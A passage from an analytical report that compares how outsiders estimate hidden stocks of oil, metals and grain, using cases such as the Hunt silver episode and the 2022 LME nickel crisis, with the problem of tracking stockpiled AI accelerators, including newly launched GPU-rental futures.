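A registry would not cover every old chip. Smugglers and their customers would have little reason to register, and a US law might not bind a foreign company that bought its chips from another foreign company years ago. Finding those chips would still take intelligence work and, as Scher and colleagues propose, challenge inspections of suspected sites. An inspector who found undeclared chips could look up their first buyers in the registry and trace each later sale from there.

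## What does the monitoring of oil, metals and grain teach?

For decades, oil traders and agriculture ministries have had to use production figures, shadows on storage tanks and brokers' reports to work out who is holding back supplies, without anything like the chip registry that CNAS proposed. Outsiders would have to use similar methods to find stockpiled accelerators today, and those methods have a mixed record.

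### Oil stocks that China does not publish

Members of the International Energy Agency, a group of mostly rich oil-importing countries, report their oil stocks every month. China, the world's largest importer, is not a full member and does not publish its total. Outsiders estimate the change in its stocks from figures it does publish:

change in crude stocks = production + imports − exports − refinery use

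In 2024 China produced about 4.3 million barrels of crude a day, imported 11.0 million and refined 14.1 million. It exported very little, so about 1.2 million barrels a day should have gone into storage, or more than 400 million over the year.

This result is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers can change it a lot. If refineries used 2% more crude than they reported, the true addition to stocks was about 0.9 million barrels a day, a quarter less than calculated. The balance also gives only the change in stocks, so an analyst who starts from the wrong total will have the same error in every later year's total.

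Satellites provide a separate check because most large crude tanks have a floating roof, which rests on the oil to limit evaporation and sinks as the tank empties. The tank's wall casts one shadow on the ground outside and another on the roof inside. The sun is at the same angle for both, so their lengths show how far the roof has sunk:

share of the tank that is full = 1 − (inner shadow ÷ outer shadow)

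If an oil tank's wall casts a 20-metre shadow on the ground and a 5-metre shadow on the floating roof inside, the tank is three-quarters full. Analysts multiply that fraction by the tank's capacity and repeat the measurement for every tank they know about. Radar satellites can measure the height of the roofs through cloud.

Neither method gives a firm total for China. Satellites cannot measure oil in underground caverns, where China keeps part of its strategic reserve. Firms that measured tanks in 2024 found a much smaller rise than the balance implied, which underground storage or unreported refining could explain. Published estimates of China's crude stocks at the end of 2025 ranged from roughly 1.1 billion to 1.4 billion barrels, a difference of about four weeks of imports. Strategic and commercial oil can also share a site, so measuring the tanks does not show how much of the oil is a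 government reserve.

Epoch's ownership estimates use the same kind of subtraction to calculate the unattributed residual. But oil analysts can check their result against an independent measurement of the stock, and nobody can do that for chips in a warehouse. Oil can be measured this way because it is bulky. At $70 a barrel, $3 billion buys about 43 million barrels, enough to fill 86 tanks of 500,000 barrels each. For the same money, Amazon gets about 60,000 GPUs, which take up roughly a tenth of one large warehouse.

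### Warehouse receipts and large-trader reports

Metal exchanges have much better information about physical stocks because they approve the warehouses. The London Metal Exchange (LME), the largest market for industrial metals, has a network of 550 warehouses, according to LME (2023). Traders can settle contracts with metal from these warehouses, though fewer than 1% of contracts end in delivery. Each lot has a warrant, a document that gives its holder title to that lot. The exchange publishes the tonnage in its warehouses every working day.

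Warrants are the closest equivalent in these markets to a chip registry, and they share some of its weaknesses. An owner can cancel a warrant and move the metal to private storage, where it is no longer counted in the daily figures. Since 2020 the LME has also published monthly figures for some metal without warrants, but only if the owner has agreed that it could later go on warrant.

A warrant can also be wrong about what is in the warehouse. In March 2023 the LME cancelled nine nickel warrants, covering 54 tonnes, after inspectors found bags of stones instead of nickel. In the Supermicro case, US inspectors allegedly encountered replica servers instead of real ones.

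Futures regulators monitor contracts as well as metal. A futures contract fixes a price today for a purchase on a later date. A trader who buys contracts holds a long position and gains if the price rises, while a trader who sells them holds a short position and gains if it falls. In the United States, brokers send the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) a daily report on customers whose positions reach a set level, such as 150 silver contracts of 5,000 ounces each. Brokers also identify who owns and controls each account, so the CFTC can add up a trader's positions across brokers. The public sees only weekly totals by type of trader.

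Large-trader reporting therefore combines one buyer's purchases from several sellers, which chip officials have not yet worked out how to do. It covers only contracts traded on an exchange.

### Silver and copper

American officials could see the most famous silver position as it grew. Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, bought silver futures in 1979 and took delivery of the metal instead of selling the contracts before they expired. By the highest estimates, they and their Saudi partners controlled about 200 million ounces at the peak, counting both bars and futures. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to about $50 in January 1980.

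Officials took longer to find out who owned some of the related positions, because foreign banks and brokers held them for clients. They also had to decide what the Hunts intended. The brothers said they wanted protection from inflation, which was a lawful reason to buy silver. Comex, the New York metals exchange, limited the size of positions in early January 1980 and stopped most new buying two weeks later. By 27 March silver had fallen below $11.

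The CFTC told exchanges in 1981 to limit speculative positions in all their active contracts. In 1988, eight years after the price of silver collapsed, a New York jury found the Hunt brothers liable for conspiring to manipulate the silver market.

Silver, like chips, packs a great deal of value into a small space. A hundred million ounces would make a cube less than 7 metres high. The Hunts' case suggests that even good figures on a stockpile may not settle whether its owner is hoarding. Officials faced the same difficulty with the boxed equipment at Megaspeed's site.

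With copper, the exchange could see the metal but for years did not act on what it saw. Yasuo Hamanaka, chief copper trader at the Japanese company Sumitomo, built up large futures positions in London and bought much of the copper in LME warehouses. At times in late 1995, Sumitomo controlled nearly all of that copper. Companies that had sold copper futures then had to buy metal from Sumitomo or pay it a high price to postpone delivery.

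The published warehouse figures gave the tonnage of copper but not its owners, so they didn't show how concentrated ownership was. The LME had received a warning about Hamanaka from a copper broker in 1991. But Sumitomo was a large, respected company with real customers for copper, and its size made big positions seem normal. The scheme collapsed in 1996, when Sumitomo announced losses that it later put at $2.6 billion. It paid $150 million in 1998 to settle the CFTC's case.

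The LME responded with rules about ownership. Since 1998, anyone who controls half or more of the available warrants and contracts close to delivery has had to lend metal to others at a capped price. The exchange also publishes the size of dominant holdings in bands, such as 50–79% of the stock, without naming the holder. A government could similarly announce that one unnamed company held more than half of the country's idle accelerators, which would alert customers and competition authorities without revealing the company's construction plans. But in a market with only a few large buyers, rivals might easily guess the name.

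### London nickel in March 2022

In March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange rose from $27,080 to $101,365 a tonne within three trading days, and the exchange suspended trading. The consultancy Oliver Wyman, which investigated the causes on the exchange's behalf, found that several companies had built up very large short positions long before, ostensibly to hedge against a fall in the price of the nickel they produced.

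A short position loses money when the price rises, and the holder has to pay cash, known as margin, to cover the loss. When nickel prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, smaller producers bought contracts to close their short positions. Their purchases raised the price further, which led to more demands for margin and more buying. LME members paid nearly $16 billion in margin between 4 and 8 March.

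Four market users each had short positions of 13,000 to 24,000 lots of 6 tonnes. Together they must have been short at least 63,000 lots (378,000 tonnes), nearly five times the 80,000 tonnes of nickel then on warrant. Their contracts were hard to see because most of the four had spread them across several brokers and some had placed them entirely off the exchange, in private "over-the-counter" agreements. Each broker knew only about its own contracts with a customer.

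The exchange's controls did not make up for this. Its position limits were too high to restrain trading, according to Oliver Wyman. It could also ask traders to explain positions above certain sizes, called accountability levels, but its enquiries failed to identify the largest positions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, later found that the LME could not see some of the private positions that helped cause the price rise, according to Fastmarkets' *Accountability still in question over LME nickel saga*.

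Some of the missing information was already in the press. On 14 February, three weeks before the crisis, Bloomberg reported rumours of large short positions and of an unidentified buyer who held 50–80% of the LME's nickel. Oliver Wyman found that three entities owned 89% of the warrants shortly before the crisis. The rumours were a useful lead, but the exchange could not use them to measure the private positions. Leaks about Amazon's racks and the H200s in Hong Kong have been similarly useful leads for chips.

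Within months, the LME announced that members would have to report over-the-counter positions from 18 July 2022 (LME, 2022). The requirement covers every metal deliverable against an LME contract, according to City AM's *Long-awaited report delivers damning verdict on LME nickel chaos*, and the exchange also limited daily price moves to 15%. Oliver Wyman suggested that members alert the exchange when a customer's position passes a set size or a customer misses a large margin payment. The FCA fined the LME £9,245,900 over the episode (*Final Notice*, 2025).

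These reports still leave a gap, because the LME can impose rules only on its members. Two companies that are not members can make a private contract at the LME price without telling the exchange.

A chip buyer could similarly split its orders between Nvidia, two server assemblers and a distributor, and no seller would know the total. If all four had to report their sales and the buyer's ultimate parent to one agency, the agency could add up the orders. BIS's new monthly reports already include ultimate parents, but only for certain shipments to five countries. The LME could see nickel trading on its own exchange, but that was not enough, which suggests extending such reports to the less formal parts of the market before a crisis.

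The comparison is limited because a stock of chips cannot exceed the number that manufacturers have made, whereas the nickel companies' hidden promises to sell could greatly exceed the metal in existence.

### Grain in private stores

The G20 group of large economies created the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in 2011, after two sharp rises in food prices in four years. Some governments had banned exports or bought in panic, partly because they did not know how much grain others had. AMIS covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Participating countries send it figures on production, trade, use and stocks, and its secretariat at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publishes a regular market report. Officials can also meet at short notice when prices jump.

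Grain stocks are the weakest part of the data. The US government surveys farms and commercial stores every quarter, but few countries do anything similar. Most estimate stocks by subtracting exports and use from supply, so errors in any of those figures carry over into the stock estimate. Farmers, traders, mills and households may each keep some grain, and many have no duty to report it. The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) has no inspectors and relies on what governments choose to send.

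China makes this uncertainty much larger. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that China holds about half of the world's wheat stocks and two-thirds of the world's maize stocks, but China keeps the size of its state reserves secret.

In 2018 China's statistics office raised its estimates of the past decade's maize harvests. The US Department of Agriculture then raised its forecast of China's maize stocks from about 58 million tonnes to 207 million, which nearly doubled its forecast of world stocks, though no grain had moved. Prices hardly changed, because almost none of that maize was available to foreign buyers. Many analysts now look at stocks outside China separately.

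Epoch made a smaller correction of the same kind in April 2026, of about 1 million H100e. The maize revision also shows why it helps to separate a country's stock from what others could obtain. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong count towards the world's supply of chips, but they are of little use to a company in Shenzhen that cannot import them.

AMIS could be a model for governments that want to share chip figures without accepting inspections. Its main purpose was reassurance, and a similar system for chips might provide that too. But a government that suspected a rival of hiding chips would learn little from it, because the rival would report its own figures.

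### The 2021 request to chip companies

The US government tried something closer to a census during the semiconductor shortage of 2021. Carmakers had stopped production lines for lack of cheap chips, and companies in the supply chain were accusing one another of hoarding. In September the Commerce Department asked chipmakers, distributors and chip users to report their inventories, orders and sales by 8 November. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had legal tools to compel companies that refused.

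More than 150 companies and other organisations responded. The department reported in January 2022 that chip users' median inventory of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. A factory with five days of chips may have to close if a storm or an outbreak of disease stops a supplier for a week. The figure was therefore strong evidence that the shortage was real.

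It was much weaker evidence about hoarding. Suppose 95 of 100 companies have four days' supply and the other five have 200 days' supply. The median is four days, but if all 100 use chips at the same rate, those five hold nearly three-quarters of the stock. To find a hoarder, officials would need to know the largest inventories. A company that wanted to hide its stock could also have ignored a voluntary request or answered it selectively.

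Companies objected most to questions about their customers. The department had asked chipmakers to name the three largest buyers of each product, and manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea feared that this would break confidentiality agreements or help American rivals. TSMC said it would not disclose confidential customer data, and Samsung also left out customer details. Without those names, officials could not trace chips from maker to buyer, a method they might have used to check the inventories that users declared.

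A request about AI accelerators could be simpler, because a few models from a handful of designers account for most of the world's AI computing capacity, while officials in 2021 were dealing with thousands of chip types. But officials would have to change the question. A carmaker's inventory in days is its stock of chips divided by the number it uses each day, and a chip leaves the stock for good once it is fitted. For a cloud company, the useful figure is the number of uninstalled accelerators divided by the number it installs each day. CoreWeave's shortest deployment lag, 0.4 quarters, is about 36 days on this measure.

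### How accelerators differ from commodities

The older methods depend on properties of oil, metals and grain that accelerators may not share. The table compares the five most important properties.

| Property | Oil, metals and grain | AI accelerators | Consequence for an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | Many farms, mines and wells | A few designers and manufacturers | Sellers' records could cover most new supply |
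| Identity of each unit | Oil and grain mix in storage; warehoused metal has warrants by the lot | Serial numbers | One missing chip is traceable if its sellers kept records |
| Loss of value | Slow for metals, faster for grain | Fast, as new generations arrive | A long-term reserve is expensive |
| Space needed | Large for oil and grain, small for silver | Small | Pictures from above reveal little about stored chips |
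| Effect of use | Use destroys oil and grain; metal is recyclable | The chip still exists | An observer cannot subtract chips that are in use |

The last property changes what an observer subtracts. A barrel of oil leaves the accounts once a refinery uses it, but an accelerator that has run for two years still has to be counted, and its owner can switch it to a different task or move it to a warehouse tomorrow. An observer of chips must therefore count everything ever sold, minus whatever owners have scrapped. If designers sell 10 million H100e in one year and 25 million in the next, all 35 million belong in the account, apart from the few that have failed.

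Counting only stored chips would therefore miss much of what a hoarder could do. A year's supply of wheat in storage is an obvious reserve, but a cloud company with no idle chips may still be able to put 100,000 GPUs on a new project by cancelling other work.

China can store crude in a cavern for ten years and still refine it, but ten-year-old accelerators would be nearly worthless for training leading models. So unless export controls keep old chips valuable, a hoarder has to use or sell them within a few years, and either step gives observers another chance to notice the stockpile.

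Serial numbers are useful only if governments can follow later sales, and nobody has learned how to do that for individual units by monitoring oil or grain. Metal warrants come closest, but they cover metal only while it is in the warehouse.

### Futures on GPU rental

On 3 December 2026 an EU-regulated trading venue launched futures on the rental prices of the H100, H200, B200 and B300 accelerators, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), a press release from the company that supplies the venue's technology. The Cypriot securities regulator supervises the venue's operator, which admits only professional traders, according to *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue*.

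The main American contracts were still waiting for approval. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) announced H100 and B200 futures for 5 October, but the CFTC extended its review to 9 November (东方财富网, *CFTC延长审查期限，算力期货上市受阻*, 2026) and later to 8 January 2027. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product.

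Other companies have similar plans, though no launch is confirmed. Nodal Exchange intends to use the same price indexes as the European venue, and the exchange group ICE is developing a contract on a different benchmark (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). Architect Financial Technologies (2026) announced in January that its Bermuda-regulated exchange would soon list GPU-rental futures with no expiry date, subject to approval.

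The European contracts and CME's planned ones settle in cash. If a buyer agrees on $5 an hour and the rental index is at $6 when the contract expires, the seller pays the buyer $1 for each hour in the contract. Nobody delivers a GPU, so these markets need no approved warehouses and will produce no warehouse reports.

Anyone looking for stockpiled accelerators also lacks a clue that oil traders get from comparing the futures price with today's price. Anyone with spare storage can buy oil now and sell it later, so the futures price cannot stay far above today's price. If it is far below today's price, stocks are probably low, since anyone with oil to spare would be selling it now. This reasoning doesn't carry over to computing time, which cannot be stored because an unused hour is lost, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. GPUs can be stored, and if traders expected a large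 idle stock to come into use next June, the June futures contract for computing time might fall. But it might equally fall because they expected a faster chip.

The CFTC's existing rules would require large positions in the American contracts to be reported. CME's notice gives no reporting level, but the CFTC's default for products without one of their own is 25 contracts. Each CME contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for an average month, so the default would apply to anyone exposed to the rent of at least 25 GPUs for a month. Members of EU trading venues must report their own and their customers' positions in commodity derivatives every day. The legal definition of these derivatives includes contracts on the price of a service, so the requirement probably covers the Cypriot venue's futures.

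These reports would count futures contracts and wouldn't show who has chips, so their threshold of 25 contracts isn't comparable to the 10,000 or so H100s that satellites can find. They would include an investment fund that held 50,000 contracts and no GPUs, and would miss someone who had 50,000 GPUs in crates but traded no futures.

Even a chip owner's position would be easy to misread. A cloud company that wanted to fix its income from 1,000 GPUs for three years would sell 1,000 contracts for each of 36 months. Its report would list 36,000 contracts, and an official who assumed each contract represented a different GPU would estimate the fleet at 36 times its actual size.

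Futures could nevertheless give regulators a reason to ask about physical chips, because a holder might keep GPUs off the rental market to raise the index. This would be expensive, since leaving 10,000 GPUs unrented for a month at $3 an hour would lose the holder $21.9 million in rent. If the holder had also bought 20,000 CME contracts, it would gain $14.6 million for every dollar the index rose, so the index would have to rise by $1.50 just to cover the lost rent. A large provider might find it cheaper to change its advertised price, if the index used that price.

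The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) raises both possibilities. The commission understands that most prices come from private deals between two companies, and worries that dominant providers could influence an index. It asks how to estimate the supply of compute, how concentrated the suppliers are, and whether position limits are appropriate. It also asks whether exchanges should have to arrange information-sharing with every provider whose prices enter an index.

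That last idea could give exchanges access to some cloud companies' records of available and rented GPUs. Price services alone do not provide these records. S&P Global Energy's new daily figures, for instance, cover the cost of renting four Nvidia models but not how many are for rent. Even with information-sharing, an exchange would get data only from companies that offer their chips to customers, so it would miss accelerators that a buyer stored for its own later use.
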